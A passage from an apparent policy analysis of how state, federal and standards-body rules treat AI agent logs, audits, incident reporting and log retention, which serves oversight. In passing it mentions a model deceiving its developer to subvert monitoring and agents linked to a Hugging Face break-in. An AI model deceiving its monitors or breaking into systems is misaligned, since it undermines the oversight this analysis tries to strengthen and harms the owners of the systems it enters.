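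State officials see less than the auditor does. The company has 30 days to publish a redacted report and send a copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted version. The company must keep that version for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years, but nothing requires it to keep the logs the report is based on.

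The law requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one occurred. A company that never reads its logs may never learn enough, which gives companies a reason not to look. The law also defines these incidents narrowly. Under the Senate's text, loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, which the Hugging Face break-in did not. A model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring also counts, but only if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, which could be disputed at length.

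### The FRONTIER Act

The federal bill would give outsiders stronger rights. It was introduced on July 23, 2026, and went to two House committees the same day (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported on September 17 that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

The bill has two tiers of audit. A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years would need an annual compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. A developer with revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion would also have to retain a federally licensed verifier to judge whether the company's safeguards are adequate and whether the company follows its own framework.

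The verifier could request unredacted records and access to staff and systems at any time. At least every six months, it would send a report to the company and the Commerce Department simultaneously, so the company couldn't suppress it. The report would have to describe any material limit on the verifier's access. A company that withheld access could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. In Illinois, the maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million.

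The bill also covers more incidents, including any loss of control over a model, with or without an injury. It would probably have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in within 72 hours. OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs weeks before they linked the break-in to the company's agents. An investigator would need records of those warning signs and the staff's response to decide when the 72 hours began.

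Retention is again the weak point. The company and the verifier would have to keep each report and its supporting materials for five years, and officials could ask to see both. But a second auditor may need logs that the report did not rely on. If the verifier's report relied only on the runs that a model judge had flagged, the company could delete the others. The bill allows the government to order a second assessment to reproduce the first one's findings. That assessment could still confirm the findings, but without the deleted logs it could not find any cases the judge had missed.

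If Congress passes the bill, it may replace the Illinois audit. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, lists SB 315 among the state laws that the bill's preemption clause targets. Preemption means that federal law overrides state law on the same subject.

### What the voluntary standards cover

The two NIST drafts are the least useful for this purpose. AI 300-1, from July 2026, provides templates for publicly documenting models and datasets, and leaves whole systems to future work. The harness is part of the system, so the templates have no defined place for its retry rules and permission settings. AI 200-2, an August draft on evaluation, warns that benchmarks often measure proxies, which is a good reason to read logs. However, Zhao found no rule in either draft specifying which records would settle a claim about an agent.

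The IETF draft, AIMS, describes how agents should identify themselves and obtain permission to act. It requires implementers to keep tamper-evident audit records with at least seven fields. One field records the requested action, but Zhao points out that none records the details that determine its effect. In the kettle example, a record with only these fields could show that the agent requested a refund, but not the amount or the recipient, so a refund to the wrong customer would look the same as one to the right customer. The draft dates from September 2026 and is still a work in progress.

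OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard fills part of this gap. It requires logs of AI interactions with their session context and, for security-critical actions that an agent initiates, records of "approver identity, timestamp, action parameters, and decision outcomes". These requirements would capture the $80 and the person who approved it, but neither mentions repeated attempts or a replacement model, so a company could meet both and still have no record of why the shop paid twice.

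Two standards deal specifically with AI logging. ISO/IEC 24970 reached its final-draft stage in August 2026, and the European draft prEN 18229-1 was awaiting approval in late September. The European draft could matter more to the AI Act, because a company that follows a standard formally recognised by the Commission is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. It could therefore supply the detail that Article 12 lacks. Zhao could not read either draft, so outside researchers have had little chance to check whether logs that follow these standards would contain what an auditor needs.

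The Singapore Consensus has the fullest description of an agent log. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries worked on the document, and its auditability principle is that authorised parties should be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions. It divides up the work as follows:

- The agent's developer builds logging that captures inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning. It also gives users a way to inspect what the agent did for them.
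- The deployer protects the logs against tampering and sets up alerts.
- When several agents work together, whoever runs the system that coordinates them keeps their records consistent.

Part of the principle calls for a record of how retrieved information influenced the agent's decisions. A harness can't observe that influence, as the case of the stolen passwords showed.

Bengio and colleagues also say regulators and standards bodies are converging on audit trails that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions. Their examples don't quite support this. Article 12 requires automatic recording but not protection against tampering. A Chinese government-backed framework that they cite calls for operators to log system and user activities, which could mean much less than a full record of decisions.

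### Where format and access might meet

None of these laws and standards both defines a format for agent logs and gives independent auditors a right to read them. The US measures grant access to logs but don't define them or require anyone to keep them. The IETF and OWASP specify what logs should contain but can't give anyone access. The EU's rules for high-risk systems come closest, since they require logs and let authorities read them, but they don't yet define the format or give independent auditors access.

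The gap could close without a new law. Illinois requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards. If the framework said that the developer follows ISO/IEC 24970, the auditor would have to check that it does, and could demand the logs. However, the developer would have to make this commitment voluntarily, and could later withdraw it by publishing a justification.

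The FRONTIER Act would allow a more dependable solution. It instructs the Commerce Department to set minimum requirements for verifiers' assessments and companies' frameworks. The bill doesn't instruct the department to require particular log fields, but the department could presumably do so through these rules, which would add a format to an existing right of access.

### Whether to fix a standard now

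The best argument for acting soon is that people can fix a log's format later, for example when two companies use different names for a timeout, but they can't recover events the harness never recorded, such as retries. The first Illinois audits and the EU's logging duties are due within a month of each other, around the end of 2027, so companies will have to build their logging before then, whether or not they have a standard to follow.

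A common format would also reduce the work of auditing. If 16 agent frameworks each have their own format and five auditors each have their own tool, connecting every framework to every tool could take 16 × 5 = 80 converters. With a common format, it would take 16 + 5 = 21. The reduction grows with the number of auditors, and small auditors would benefit most because they have the fewest resources for writing converters.

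People who prefer to wait can point to OpenTelemetry's conventions, which are still in development and have already renamed at least one field. A law that had specified the old name would have left companies to choose between complying with it and using the updated software. The contents of logs are also changing, and a standard built around written reasoning would become less useful as models write less of it down. A company that has recorded everything on a required list may also see no reason to record more.

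Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* supports the bill because the bill would create a market in which verifiers compete and build track records. The article traces this idea to a 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark, in which the government sets objectives and licensed private regulators compete to find the best way to meet them. Under the bill, each verifier would propose its own methods. Mandating specific methods now might lock in poor ones because, as Cotra has argued, there are no settled methods yet for measuring some of the most important risks.

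This is a good reason not to standardise how auditors read logs, but it hardly applies to what companies record. Verifiers can compete on method only if the evidence is available to all of them. If one company records every retry and another records none, a difference between two verifiers' findings may come from the logs rather than the verifiers' skill.

Objections about changing formats mostly concern field names and file types. A standard could leave those to a specification that is updated over time and require logs to record a short list of facts. The list could start with the six facts that an auditor needs to explain a run, from the attempt number to the harness version, and add the details that determine each action's effect. None of these facts depends on the model's written reasoning. Zhao recommends much of this, including approvals tied to the exact action and defined fields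 for system controls such as approval gates. Zhao also suggests naming a second system, such as a gateway, to keep its own record of every type of consequential action, and routinely comparing that record with the harness log.

A retention period is just as easy to set now. To cover everything since the last audit, a company has to keep its logs for at least the interval between audits plus the time the next audit takes. If an audit takes three months, that means 15 months for the annual audits in Illinois and nine months for the FRONTIER Act's six-monthly reports. The EU's six-month minimum would be too short for either. Privacy concerns would make it hard to justify keeping customers' messages for 15 months, but a company could keep the telemetry for the whole period and delete most of the messages earlier.
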